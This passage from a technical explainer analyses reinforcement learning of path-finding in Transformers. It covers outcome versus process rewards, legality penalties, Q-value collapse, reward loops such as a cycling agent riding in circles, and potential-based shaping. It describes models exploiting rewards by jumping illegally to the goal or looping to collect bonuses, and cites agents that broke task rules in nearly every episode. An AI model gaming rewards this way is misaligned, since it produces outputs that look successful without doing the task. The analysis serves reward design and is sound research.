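$$-N_k+p_k\sum_{k'}N_{k'}$$

where N_k is the number of times a valid path in the batch moves to k, and p_k is the model's probability of writing k. Suppose a batch contains ten valid paths from S to T, and at S the model gives A a probability of 0.4, B 0.3, and each of the other three tokens 0.1. All ten paths go to A, so the gradient is −10 + 4 = −6 for A, 3 for B and 1 for each of the others. Gradient descent moves each logit against its gradient, which raises A and lowers the rest. The illegal jump to B loses probability even though B lies on every valid path.

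Theorem 4.2 generalises this example. An incorrect next node never appears in a valid path, so its N_k is 0 and the gradient for its logit is positive, and training keeps lowering that logit. Training lowers the logits of dead ends and illegal jumps in the same way. The method needs some valid paths to start with, because if a batch contains none, the gradient is zero everywhere and the model learns nothing. The base model in Wang et al. generated many valid paths.

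### The loss of diversity under policy gradient

Policy gradient has its own weakness, because the model gradually stops using most of the valid plans it knows. Suppose a node has two correct next nodes, each with a probability of 0.5, and a batch of ten valid paths splits six to four. The gradients are −1 and 1, so the first node becomes slightly more likely. The model draws its next batch from the new probabilities, so on average that batch leaves the logits unchanged. Nothing pulls the two nodes back towards equal probability, and chance differences accumulate.

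Theorem 4.3 applies to a model that has stopped making incorrect moves. The expected Kullback–Leibler divergence between a uniform distribution over the correct next nodes and the model's own distribution never falls from one update to the next. This divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. In the experiment, Wang et al. sampled 100 paths for each source–target pair and counted the distinct valid ones. The count kept falling after training accuracy had reached 100%, until the model produced only one path per pair. Accuracy on the test pairs also fell as training continued.

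A common remedy is to penalise the model for moving away from the base model, again measured by KL divergence. By Theorem 4.4, any next node that keeps a positive probability at a stable point has a probability proportional to

$$q^{\text{base}}_k\,e^{\,p_k/\lambda}$$

Here q^base_k is the base model's probability for node k, p_k now stands for the probability that a path taking this step is valid, and λ is the strength of the penalty. Two steps that are equally likely to succeed keep the ratio they had in the base model, which preserves diversity. The penalty also preserves the base model's mistakes. The probability of a step that always succeeds, relative to one that always fails, rises from its base-model value by a factor of about 22,000 at λ = 0.1 but only 2.7 at λ = 1. When Wang et al. trained on a mixture of familiar and new pairs, strong penalties made the new pairs harder to learn,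 while training without a penalty made the model forget familiar pairs that were missing from the reinforcement-learning data. A weak penalty of λ = 0.0001 gave the best balance.

### Proofs that an outcome reward can be enough

Two other papers from 2026 prove that policy gradient can learn graph tasks from an outcome reward, given suitable training examples. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) studies a prompt that lists the edges of two separate chains of n nodes and then names a starting node. The model must find the last node of the starting node's chain. It can write intermediate nodes, but the reward depends only on the last node it writes.

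This reward, like the hackable reward for reaching T by any route, doesn't check whether the steps follow edges. Jumping doesn't help here because the prompt doesn't reveal which end is correct. In the analysis by Ran-Milo and colleagues, a model that jumps to a distant part of the graph is equally likely to finish at either end, so it gets only half of the reward on average. A model can still wander back and forth within the correct chain for any number of steps and get almost the full reward. Even so, Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that training leads to a model that walks straight along the chain, one edge at a time.

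The result depends on easy examples. If a fixed share of the training prompts start within a constant distance of the end, the model learns in time that grows with n². The theorem also requires all other prompts to start far from the end, although the experiments suggest that this isn't necessary. If every prompt starts at a distance from the end that grows in proportion to n, the model's behaviour stays almost unchanged even after training for a time exponential in n. The model almost always makes a jump before it reaches the end, so the reward carries hardly any information about its individual steps.

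Ran-Milo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a general-purpose language model, to solve systems of arithmetic equations. On test problems at difficulty level 15, the model reached 52.9% accuracy when trained only on that level and 96.2% when trained on an even mix of levels 1 to 15. Training on a mix of levels 1 to 10, which contained no problems as hard as the test, still gave 91.6%. The theory covers a much simpler model, with one linear layer, an initial preference for moving forwards, and a mask that stops it from repeating the previous node.

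In the tree search task from Yang and colleagues, the agent must explore because it sees only the nodes it visits. Each internal node has k children, one leaf is the goal, and the agent earns a reward only when it reaches that leaf. This set-up lacks most of the conditions behind the collapse in Q-learning. The state is the full history, the number of moves is limited, an illegal action ends the episode, and training uses policy gradient.

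What the agent learns also depends on the depth of the trees it trains on. After training only on trees of depth 1, where every child of the root is a leaf, the agent almost always succeeds at that depth, but its success rate on trees of depth l is at most on the order of 1/k^(l−1). It has learned to return from a wrong leaf and to avoid repeating a choice, but not to leave an internal node once it has tried all of that node's children. Further training on trees of depth 2 teaches it to do this, and its success rate on deeper trees then comes arbitrarily close to 1, up to the maximum depth the theorem covers.

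## Rewarding the goal and penalising illegal steps

The reward that kept Q-learning from collapsing in Wang et al. has two terms. The model earns 1 when it writes the target, and it loses 1 when it writes a node that has no edge from the current one. With i as the target, j as the current node and k as the next node, the reward is

$$\mathbf{1}[k=i]-\mathbf{1}[\text{no edge from } j \text{ to } k]$$

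Unlike the outcome reward, this process reward gives 1 for reaching the target even when the path is invalid. On the five-node map (S → A → B → T, with a dead end at D), the valid plan S A B T earns 0, 0 and 1 for its three steps. The path S B T loses 1 for the illegal jump to B and earns 1 at T, for a total of 0. The path S T earns and loses 1 on its only step, so it also totals 0. No path with an illegal step can total more than 0.

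Each step's reward depends only on the target, the current node and the next node, and f(i,j)[k] records all three. B→T earns 1 after S B as well as after S A B, because the penalty for jumping from S to B was already applied at that step. f(i,j)[k] therefore doesn't need to record how the model reached B.

### The Q-values at convergence

Theorem 5.2 keeps two assumptions from the theorem on outcome rewards: the logits depend only on the target and the current node, and exploration is persistent. It adds that every Q-value starts at zero. Under these conditions, training converges to

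$$f(i,j)[k]\to A[j,k]+R[i,k]-1$$

where A is adjacency and R is reachability, as before. A move therefore has a Q-value of 1 if it is legal and leads to a node that can reach the target, 0 if it meets only one of these conditions, and −1 if it meets neither. At S, with T as the target, the values are as follows.

| Next token | Reward for the step | Best Q-value afterwards | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|
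| A, the correct step | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| D, the dead end | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, an illegal jump | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| T, an illegal jump to the goal | 1 − 1 = 0 | none, as the path ends | 0 |
| S, an illegal repeat | −1 | 1 | 0 |

No move from S has a value of −1. An example elsewhere is A→D, which follows no road and leads to a dead end.

The proof treats the final move separately. Writing the target ends the path, so the Bellman target is just the reward, which is 1 if the edge exists and 0 if it doesn't. After t updates with step size η, the Q-value of this move is

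$$f(i,j)[i]=\big(1-(1-2\eta)^t\big)\,A[j,i]$$

With η = 0.25, the Q-value of B→T is 0.5 after one update, 0.75 after two and 0.875 after three. It always approaches 1, whereas with the outcome reward it depended on how many of the model's paths through B were valid.

For any other move, the Bellman target is A[j,k] − 1 plus the highest Q-value at k. If k has an edge to the target, that highest value approaches 1. The same then holds for any node with an edge to k, and eventually for every node that can reach the target. If k can't reach the target, its legal moves lead only to nodes that can't reach it either. Its illegal moves are worth at most −1 + 1 = 0, and the illegal move straight to the target is worth exactly 0, so the highest value at k is 0. Adding these values to A[j,k] − 1 gives the limits in the theorem.

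The penalty affects the Q-values at S before the goal reward does. Suppose training updates every Q-value on the map once per round, with η = 0.25. The penalty lowers the value of S→B to −0.5 in the first round, and the value then climbs back towards 0 as B becomes more valuable. The value of S→A stays at 0 until the third round, when the goal reward has spread back far enough to raise it to 0.125.

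Starting the Q-values at zero matters when the graph has legal loops. With the outcome reward, a high starting value for repeating B could never fall. The penalty for illegal steps fixes this, because if repeating B has the highest Q-value at B, its Bellman target is 1 lower than its current value. A legal loop, such as the roads between D and E in the earlier example, carries no penalty, so it can keep a false value. If all Q-values start at zero, none can rise above 1, and the values in that loop stay at 0.

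Wang et al. began reinforcement learning from a model trained on example paths, so its logits did not start at zero. On a graph without legal loops, the starting logits do not affect the solution. Any endless path on such a graph must keep taking illegal steps and incurring penalties, which meets the condition for a unique solution in stochastic shortest-path theory.

### What each term contributes

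Without the penalty, this reward is the hackable one described earlier, which is given for any arrival at T. The best move at S is then the illegal jump to T if future rewards are discounted. If they aren't, all five tokens have a value of 1, and the legal plan has no advantage.

Without the goal reward, a path can earn at most 0, and it can do so by following legal edges forever. On the five-node map, the penalty alone happens to be enough to pick out the right plan, because every legal route other than S A B T ends at D, where the next token must be illegal. If a road led from D back to S, the model could circle between S and D without penalty, and S→D would tie with S→A at 0. With only the penalty, every legal move in Blocksworld would have a value of 0, whatever the goal.

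Full-size language models show both failures when trained with policy gradients. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) trained agents on system-administration and customer-service tasks with rules such as not repeating a request that someone has just refused. With only an outcome reward, the agents solved the tasks but broke the rules in nearly every episode. Adding a penalty for each violation brought the violation rate close to zero and kept the success rate high. In a separate test, training with only the penalty reduced success to zero in every run, because an agent can avoid all penalties by doing nothing.

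These results don't completely isolate the penalty's effect, because the full method also gave credit for actions that complied with the rules and included a few demonstrations of compliance. The penalty was unreliable without these additions. On TerminalBench, a test of command-line tasks, the method cut violations from 3.71 to 0.66 per episode, but the small model solved only about a tenth of the tasks with either reward. Breaking one of these rules also doesn't make the task fail, whereas an illegal step in path-finding always invalidates the plan.

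The process reward is hackable under the definition of Skalse and colleagues, but the outcome reward is not. Consider a model that writes a valid plan half the time and otherwise reaches T after five illegal steps. Its average process reward is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−4) = −1.5. A model that wanders along legal edges and never reaches T earns 0, so it ranks higher despite never producing a plan. Q-learning still does better with the process reward than with the outcome reward, because the optimal policy writes only valid plans and the Q-values separate the correct moves from the rest. The definition compares how two rewards rank policies, so it doesn't show whether a particular algorithm can learn from either of them.

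### How large the penalty must be

Wang et al. set the penalty equal to the goal reward and did not examine other sizes. The minimum penalty below follows from the definition of Q-values and is not a result from their paper.

Let the goal reward be 1, the penalty c, and the length of the shortest legal plan L steps. The goal reward arrives on the last step, after L − 1 steps of delay, so the first move of the plan is worth γ^(L−1). Jumping straight to the target is worth 1 − c. If c is below 1, this is the best illegal route, since any other delays the goal reward, pays the penalty more than once, or both. If c is 1 or more, no illegal route is worth more than 0. The legal plan is therefore worth more than every illegal route when

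$$c>1-\gamma^{L-1}$$

For a set of tasks, L is the plan length for the pair that needs the most steps. The penalty must exceed the value given in the table.

| Steps in the shortest legal plan | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 0.39 | 0 |

The five-node map needs three steps, so a penalty of 0.1 at γ = 0.9 would fail because the illegal jump to T would be worth 0.9 and the legal plan only 0.81. In the four-block Blocksworld, three moves are enough to put every block on the table and three more to build any arrangement, so L is at most 6 and a penalty of 0.41 is enough at γ = 0.9. These figures assume a goal reward of 1, and the minimum penalty scales with that reward.

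A penalty equal to the goal reward satisfies the inequality for any plan length and any positive γ, but the legal plan's advantage can still be very small. For a 50-step plan at γ = 0.9, the correct first move is worth about 0.006 and the jump is worth 0, so a slight error in the estimates could reverse their order. A larger penalty would lower the value of the jump but not of a legal loop that never reaches the target, which would still be worth 0. Raising γ raises the value of the correct first move further above both.

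Without a discount, the correct step is worth 1 and an illegal jump is worth 1 − c, where c is the penalty. Any positive penalty therefore ranks the correct step higher, but the gap between the two values equals the penalty, so a penalty of 0.05 separates them by only 0.05.

Research on safe reinforcement learning sets penalties by the same kind of comparison. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) considers an agent that cannot leave an unsafe state after entering it and pays a penalty C at every later step. The agent may enter that state up to H steps after a bad action. If the ordinary rewards lie between 0 and 1, the paper's condition on the penalty is C > 1/γ^H − 1, which is about 1.9 for H = 10 and γ = 0.9. The required penalty grows with H because discounting weakens a penalty that arrives late. The legality penalty avoids this delay because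 it applies at the illegal step itself.

Step costs affect how large the penalty must be. *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) derives the smallest sufficient penalty for tasks without a discount. In its four-state example, the step cost is 1 and an unsafe state is closer than the goal, so the best policy goes to the unsafe state unless the penalty there exceeds 2. For path-finding with a step cost of δ and no discount, the same comparison requires a penalty c > (L − 1)δ, where L is the number of steps in the shortest plan. With a step cost of 0.1, a penalty of 1 is too small if the shortest plan takes 11 or more steps.

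Very large penalties have drawbacks too. Nangue Tasse and colleagues varied the penalty for entering lava in a small grid world from 0 to 5, and found that small penalties led to more failures and large ones to slower learning. On the five-node map, raising the penalty from 1 to 10 widens the range of Q-values from [−1, 1] to [−19, 1]. Errors on illegal moves could then dominate the squared loss, although planning depends mainly on accurate values for legal moves.

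*Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes an agent that had to steer around pillars, where a collision brought a penalty of only 0.2 per step and did not end the episode. Raising the penalty to 5 or 10 did not keep the agent as far from the pillars as a different reward did. According to the paper, a much larger penalty might overwhelm the signal to reach the goal.

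### The theorem for a linear Transformer

Theorem 5.2 treats every combination of target, current node and next node as having its own logit. With 100 nodes, that makes a million independent numbers, whereas a Transformer computes its logits from shared weights. Theorem 5.3 covers a simplified one-layer Transformer that does share weights. Its attention goes entirely to the target, its embedding and output matrices are identity matrices, it has no layer normalisation, and its feedforward part is linear. Each logit is then the sum of two weights:

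$$f(i,j)[k]=W^M[j,k]+W^V[i,k]$$

The first comes from the feedforward part and depends on the current node. The second comes from the attention's value matrix and depends on the target. For 100 nodes, the two matrices contain 20,000 weights in total.

With persistent exploration, the error in every logit is zero at a stable point. Because every target shares W^M[j,k], stability requires the errors in the logits that use it to average zero across targets, but does not directly require each one to be zero. For a fixed next node k, the error in each logit is the sum of a part a_j, which depends on the current node, and a part b_i, which depends on the target. Stability makes each a_j the negative of a weighted average of the b's, and each b_i the negative of a weighted average of the a's, so each a_j is a weighted average of all the a's. Since every combination occurs in training, all the weights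 are positive, and the largest a can equal such an average only if all the a's are the same. The b's then all equal the negative of that number, so every error is zero.

The stable points are

$$W^M[j,k]=A[j,k]-1+c_k,\qquad W^V[i,k]=R[i,k]-c_k$$

where c_k can be any number, because it cancels in the sum. The logits are A[j,k] + R[i,k] − 1, as in Theorem 5.2. The feedforward weights record which edges exist, and the attention weights record which nodes can reach each target. What the model learns about an edge while heading for one target therefore applies to every other target.

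The last step of the proof assumes an acyclic graph, one in which no chain of edges returns to its starting point. The theorem describes every stable point and doesn't require training to start from zero, so a loop between D and E could again support false values, with each node counted as able to reach T because the other one was. The theorem therefore doesn't cover Blocksworld, where every move is reversible.

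### Accuracy, off-policy training and diversity

On the random graph, Q-learning with the process reward beat policy gradient on the test pairs. However, policy gradient received only the outcome reward, while Q-learning also received a penalty at each illegal step. Q-learning's advantage may therefore come partly from the extra information in its reward. Running policy gradient with the same step penalties would separate the effect of the reward from that of the algorithm, but Wang et al. do not report such a run.

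The learned logits support the theorem more directly. In a run with attention fixed on the target, the logits of the correct next nodes became the highest and moved closer together as training continued. Wang et al. rescaled the plotted logits to lie between 0 and 1, so the plot confirms the order that the theorem predicts but not the exact values of 1, 0 and −1.

Q-learning also worked *off-policy*, learning from paths written by a different model. When the original base model wrote all the training paths, accuracy on both sets of pairs was about the same as when the model being trained wrote its own. This is possible because, with the process reward, the Bellman target for a move doesn't depend on which model chose it, so the paths only need to keep covering every move (Theorem 5.2). Off-policy learning is useful because large training systems often generate text with a compressed copy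 of the model, or in batches so large that the model has changed before it learns from them. However, the base model could already solve the training pairs, so the experiment doesn't show how well Q-learning learns from poor paths.

Another advantage of Q-learning is that it preserves the diversity of paths. Policy gradient gradually settled on one path per pair, but under Theorem 5.2 every correct next node has the same Q-value, so Q-learning should not favour one over the others. Wang et al. confirmed this by sampling paths at a range of temperatures. The *temperature* is a number that divides the logits before softmax, and lower temperatures favour the highest logits more strongly.

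Temperature matters a great deal because the Q-values are so close together. Suppose a node has 5 correct next nodes with a Q-value of 1 and 95 other tokens with a Q-value of 0. At a temperature of 1, the model picks a correct node only about one time in eight. At 0.1, it does so more than 99.9% of the time, but small errors in the Q-values also affect its choices more. If one correct node has a Q-value 0.1 higher than another, the model picks it 2.7 times as often.

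Plans also have equal Q-values only if they are equally good. Discounting makes shorter routes more valuable, which reduces diversity somewhat. *Q-Steer* (2026) used Q-values to guide models that generate molecules, some of which earn more reward than others. The guidance raised the average reward but lowered the proportion of distinct molecules with every training method and both types of network tested. The largest average fall was 0.21.

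In a second experiment on the random graph, Wang et al. included source–target pairs that the base model had not seen during imitation training. Q-learning converged more slowly than policy gradient and more slowly than in the first experiment. They suggest this may be because the base model produced many failed paths on the new pairs. Theorem 5.2 guarantees that Q-learning eventually converges, but the speed depends on how often the model makes each move along a route, and a weak model may rarely make the useful ones.

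### The Blocksworld evidence

For Blocksworld, Wang et al. trained the base model on 50,000 example paths through the 73 arrangements, using every pair of arrangements. They then applied reinforcement learning to the same pairs and checked how well the weights distinguished edges from non-edges. After imitation training, the model missed some edges, especially rare ones, even though each edge appeared at least once in the examples. Both reinforcement-learning methods improved on this, and Q-learning recovered nearly all the edges.

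This experiment measured recovered adjacency, not the accuracy of plans, and it held out no pairs for testing. A model can identify every legal move in Blocksworld and still plan badly. Under Theorem 5.2, all legal moves there have a Q-value of 1, including those that lead away from the goal, so without a discount the model can still take them, as it could with masking and an outcome reward.

### A rule that can check each step

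The process reward needs a rule for whether each step is legal. On a graph, the rule checks that the step follows an edge. Many planning problems already include such a rule because they are written in PDDL, a formal language that lists the preconditions of every action. For example, a block can move only if nothing is on top of it. The checker in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) tests each action's preconditions in the current state, then tests whether the final state meets the goal. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) uses the existing program VAL to simulate and check Blocksworld plans in the same way. Both papers use these tests to judge finished plans, but a process reward could also use the precondition test to penalise each illegal step.

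Checking whether a step is legal is much easier than checking whether it is a good one. Pisano and Navigli (2026), in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, label steps in PDDL problems automatically. Their program only has to check an action's preconditions to identify it as illegal, but to identify a dead end it has to run a planner from the resulting state and find that no plan exists. The process reward needs only the precondition check, because Q-learning learns from the goal reward which nodes can reach the target.

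PDDL defines no resulting state for an illegal action, so a designer who moves from graphs to PDDL also has to decide what happens after one. The program could end the attempt or leave the state unchanged. Either way, the action brings the model no closer to the goal, so any positive penalty ranks it below the correct step. The minimum penalty derived above matters only when an illegal step moves the model forward, as the jump from S to B does.

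Errors in the rule directly affect the Q-values. If the list of roads wrongly included one from S to B, that jump would have a Q-value of 1 at γ = 1, the same as the correct step. At γ = 0.9, the jump would have a Q-value of 0.9 and the correct step 0.81, so the model would learn to take the jump.

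## Adding rewards for progress without creating loops

A reward for the goal alone gives a weak model little to learn from. Popov and colleagues' robot arm learned nothing from the ordinary starting position until they added rewards for intermediate steps. The legality penalty in Wang et al. gives feedback at every step, but it treats all legal moves alike, whether they lead towards the goal or away from it. Designers therefore often add a *progress bonus*, a small reward for each step that brings the agent closer to the goal.

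If an agent gets a bonus for moving closer to the goal and no penalty for moving away, it can earn the same bonus repeatedly by going back and forth. This creates a *reward loop*, a cycle of states that increases the agent's total reward each time the agent goes round it.

### The bicycle that went in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. They used Sarsa(λ), which is similar to Q-learning but computes its target from the action the agent actually takes next instead of the action with the highest estimated value.

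Randløv (1998), in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"), describes the balancing task. At each time step, the agent received the bicycle's tilt, how that tilt was changing, and the angle and speed of the handlebars, then chose how hard to turn the handlebars and whether to lean. The only feedback was a punishment for falling over. On average, the agent fell about 500 times before it could stay upright for 1,000 seconds.

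Riding to the goal needed more guidance, so Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the agent for driving towards it, but at first they did not punish it for driving away. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), quote their account that the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. It earned reward while heading towards the goal on each lap and received no penalty while heading away.

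### How large a bonus creates a loop

Blocksworld allows the same behaviour because every move is reversible. Suppose the goal is a stack with red on green on blue. In arrangement X, all three blocks are on the table, and the goal is two moves away. In arrangement Y, green is on blue, and only red is left to place. The model can go from X to Y, from Y back to X, or from Y to the goal. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, and every move that reduces the distance to the goal, including the last, earns a bonus b.

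At Y, finishing earns 1 + b. If the model instead takes green off blue and puts it back forever, it earns b on every second move, starting with the second. The discounted total is

$$\gamma b+\gamma^3 b+\gamma^5 b+\dots=\frac{\gamma b}{1-\gamma^2}$$

For any γ above about 0.62, this exceeds 1 + b when

$$b>\frac{1-\gamma^2}{\gamma^2+\gamma-1}$$

Looping is worth more than finishing when the bonus exceeds about 0.27 at γ = 0.9, or only about 0.02 at γ = 0.99. For example, with a bonus of 0.5 at γ = 0.9, finishing is worth 1.5 and looping about 2.37. Raising γ makes distant goals easier to learn, as the previous section showed, but it also increases the value of looping.

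Without a discount, any positive bonus creates a loop. A length limit stops the loop from running forever, but the model still earns the most by postponing the goal. With a limit of 20 moves, it can go from X to Y, make nine round trips from Y to X and back, and reach the goal on the last move, for a total reward of 1 + 11b. The direct plan earns only 1 + 2b. Both plans are valid, so a validity check on the finished plan would accept the longer one despite its 18 wasted moves.

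### Rewarding changes in potential

The loop disappears if retreating costs as much as approaching earns, with an adjustment for the discount. Assign each state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, which can be any estimate of how promising the state is. *Potential-based shaping* adds the following term to the reward for a move from s to s′:

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proves that adding this term does not change which policies are optimal, whatever potential the designer chooses.

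In the block example, let the potential Φ be minus the distance to the goal, which is −2 at X, −1 at Y and 0 at the goal. With γ = 0.9, the shaping terms are as follows.

| Move | Calculation | Shaping term |
|---|---|---|
| X to Y | 0.9 × (−1) + 2 | 1.1 |
| Y to the goal | 0.9 × 0 + 1 | 1.0 |
| Y back to X | 0.9 × (−2) + 1 | −0.8 |

From X, the direct plan gains 1.1 + 0.9 × 1.0 = 2.0 from shaping. A round trip from X gains 1.1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.38, and repeating it forever gains 0.38/(1 − 0.81) = 2.0, the same amount. But only the direct plan earns the goal reward, worth 0.9 from X, so its total is 2.9, compared with 2.0 for looping.

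The general proof adds up the shaping terms along a path through states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ. Each potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the first and the last remain:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=\gamma^n\Phi(s_n)-\Phi(s_0)$$

If the path ends in a terminal state with a potential of 0, the first term on the right is 0. If the path never ends and γ is below 1, that term shrinks to 0 as n grows, provided that the potentials are bounded. Either way, the shaping terms add up to −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the path starts. Every policy gains the same amount from a given state, and so

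$$Q_{\text{shaped}}(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\Phi(s)$$

Shaping shifts the optimal Q-values of all actions in a state by the same amount, so the best action stays the best. Klassen notes that the same shift applies to the Q-values of any fixed policy, so shaping also preserves near-optimal policies. The original and shaped rewards rank all policies identically, which meets the demanding standard set by Skalse and colleagues.

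*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also contains a partial converse. Unless the designer knows more about the task, any change to the reward that is neither potential-based nor a multiplication by a positive constant may make a suboptimal policy look best. In path-finding, the designer knows that a valid plan never incurs the legality penalty, so adding it to the outcome reward is safe even though it isn't potential-based. Writing the current node again incurs a penalty of 1 and leaves the model at the same node, whereas a potential-based reward for that step would be 0 at γ = 1. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the theory by characterising all the changes to a reward that preserve the optimal policies of a particular task.

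### What shaping cannot repair

Because shaping preserves the ranking of actions, it also preserves any fault in that ranking. The hackable reward from the five-node map (S → A → B → T, with a dead end at D) gives 1 for any arrival at T. At γ = 0.9, the illegal jump from S to T is worth 1 and the valid plan 0.81. If the potential is minus the distance to T, Φ(S) is −3 and shaping raises both values by 3, to 4 and 3.81, so the model still does best by jumping.

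Shaping doesn't fix Q-value bias either. Under the outcome reward, every move from a given node except the move to the target has the same Q-value at a stable point. Adding a shaping term based on the target and the current node subtracts the same Φ from each of these values, so they remain equal. On the map, the values of S→A, S→D and S→B all rise by 3. Adding this kind of progress bonus to an outcome reward would therefore not prevent Q-learning from collapsing.

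Shaping also preserves the ties that the undiscounted process reward leaves between legal moves in Blocksworld, because it changes the values of moves towards and away from the goal by the same amount. To make the model prefer shorter plans, the designer has to change the objective, for instance by adding a discount.

### What shaping can speed up

Shaping can still make learning much faster. The ideal potential is each state's highest Q-value, because every state in the shaped problem then has value 0 and the model has no future rewards to estimate. On the five-node map with the process reward and γ = 1, this potential is 1 at S, A and B, and 0 at D and T. The step from S to A then earns 0 + 1 − 1 = 0, while steps from S to D, B, T or S itself each earn −1. The correct step ranks first after one update of each Q-value. Without shaping, the goal reward took three rounds to reach the step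 from S to A.

Computing that potential requires knowing which nodes can reach the target, which is most of the planning problem, so in practice designers use an approximation. Ng and colleagues tested one in a grid where an agent had to travel between opposite corners and each attempted move succeeded with probability 0.8. Their potential was minus the number of grid steps to the goal, divided by 0.8, because the agent would advance about 0.8 steps per attempt on average. For a grid where the agent had to collect numbered flags in order, they used a potential that rose with each flag. This second design would suit a plan with known intermediate goals, such as building a stack from the bottom up.

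Wiewiora shows in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent that receives the shaping terms makes the same updates as an unshaped agent whose initial Q-values are higher by each state's potential. A good potential therefore speeds up learning by acting as a good initial guess. ShiQ uses shaping in Q-learning for full-size language models.

### Conditions that are easy to break

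The discount in the shaping term must match the one in the Bellman target. Suppose a designer computes the shaping terms in the block example with γ = 0.9 but trains with the loss from Wang et al., which has no discount. Each round trip then earns 1.1 − 0.8 = 0.3, so looping again increases the total reward.

Every terminal state must have a potential of 0, including states where the model fails. Suppose a text ends when it reaches D, and a poor estimate gives D a potential of 2 and every other node 0. At γ = 0.9, the move to D earns 1.8, which is more than the valid plan's 0.81. If the text continued, leaving D would cancel this gain, but the text ends first. Setting the potential at D to 0 removes the gain. The same rule applies to a text that stops at a length limit, but the state must then record how many moves remain.

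Without a discount, paths that never end are also a danger. Klassen lists an assumption that rules them out, which is that every policy must eventually reach a terminal state when γ = 1. Suppose we add a place E to the map, with roads from D to E and back, and give D and E a potential of 2 and all other nodes 0. Under the process reward, moving from S to D earns 2, and circling between D and E adds 0, so the model keeps the 2 forever. The correct step from S is worth only 1. Potentials of 0 or less, such as minus the distance, avoid this problem because an endless path can't gain more from shaping than a finished one.

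A potential that depends on the action as well as the state can reverse the ranking of actions, because the shaping terms then add up to minus the potential of the first action, which differs between actions. Suppose a designer gives the correct step S→A a potential of 1 as a hint and gives S→D, the dead end, a potential of 0. At γ = 0.9, their shaped values are 0.81 − 1 = −0.19 and 0, so the dead end has the higher value. The agent can correct this by adding each action's potential back to its shaped value before comparing the actions.

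Training software can break the cancellation even if the designer's formula is right. If it replaces negative rewards with 0, for example, retreating from Y to X again carries no penalty. Looping from X is then worth 1.1/0.19, or about 5.8, while finishing is worth 2.9. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, stresses that the classical guarantee covers only a potential that stays fixed over time. Many current methods revise their guidance as the agent learns. If they also reuse stored rewards, the agent may learn from terms based on different potentials, which may not cancel around a loop.

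### A test for any step reward

Many step rewards don't have the potential-based form, so designers need another way to judge them. Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, compare the best actions under the process reward with those under the outcome reward. Write h for the whole history so far, and let 𝒜 be the set of legal actions with the highest Q-value at h. Their criterion is

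$$\mathcal{A}_{\text{process}}(h)\subseteq\mathcal{A}_{\text{outcome}}(h)\qquad\text{for every history } h$$

If this criterion holds, an agent that acts optimally for the process reward always takes an action that is also optimal for the outcome reward. If it fails at some history, at least one action there is optimal for the process reward but not for the outcome reward, and an agent could choose it. The criterion also fails if a good action and a bad one tie for best under the process reward.

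The progress bonus of 0.5 fails this test at Y, where its best action is to retreat. Potential-based shaping always passes if the designer meets its conditions, because the two sets are then identical. Wu and colleagues also guarantee safety when the process reward's Q-values are close enough to the outcome Q-values. If the best action's outcome Q-value exceeds that of every worse action by at least g, the process reward is safe as long as each of its Q-values differs from the corresponding outcome Q-value by less than g/2. For a 50-step plan at γ = 0.9, the correct first move leads by only about 0.006, so the Q-values could be wrong by only about 0.003.

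The test uses total future reward because immediate rewards can be misleading. On the five-node map with γ = 0.9, the potential is minus the distance, except at the dead end, D, where it is 0 because the text ends there. Moving to D earns an immediate reward of 3 and the correct step earns only 1.2, so a model that learned only from immediate rewards would go to D. The total future reward is 3.81 for the correct step and 3 for moving to D.

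Passing the test doesn't guarantee that training will work. The outcome reward passes automatically because it is compared with itself, yet Q-learning still collapsed with it in Wang et al. The test concerns only which behaviour is best under a reward, not whether an algorithm will find that behaviour.

### The tool-selection experiments

Wu and colleagues tested the criterion on a task in which the agent had to identify a hidden target among four candidates. It could consult six tools, each of which gave a noisy clue at a cost, and had to stay within a budget. A correct answer earned 1 minus a deduction that grew with the total cost of the tools used, and a wrong answer earned 0. The task was small enough for them to compute the optimal policy exactly.

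Looking ahead matters here because the four candidates form two groups. One tool helps identify the group, and two others each help tell apart the members of one group. Using the first tool may not settle the answer, but its result can show which of those two to use next. A *one-step policy*, which chooses each tool as if it had to answer immediately afterwards, can miss this benefit.

They trained six-layer Transformers with policy gradient under three rewards. The outcome reward depended only on the final answer and the cost. The one-step process reward scored how much each clue increased confidence in the answer, adjusted for cost, and gave no credit for later progress. The shaped reward added a potential-based term to the outcome reward. The potential depended mainly on the probability of the most likely answer.

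To see which strategy each model had learned, they used 1,024 histories where the optimal policy and the one-step policy chose different actions. The table gives the average over five training runs.

| Training reward | Agrees with the optimal policy | Agrees with the one-step policy |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 88.7% | 8.1% |
| One-step process | 11.4% | 86.5% |
| Shaped | 87.9% | 8.8% |

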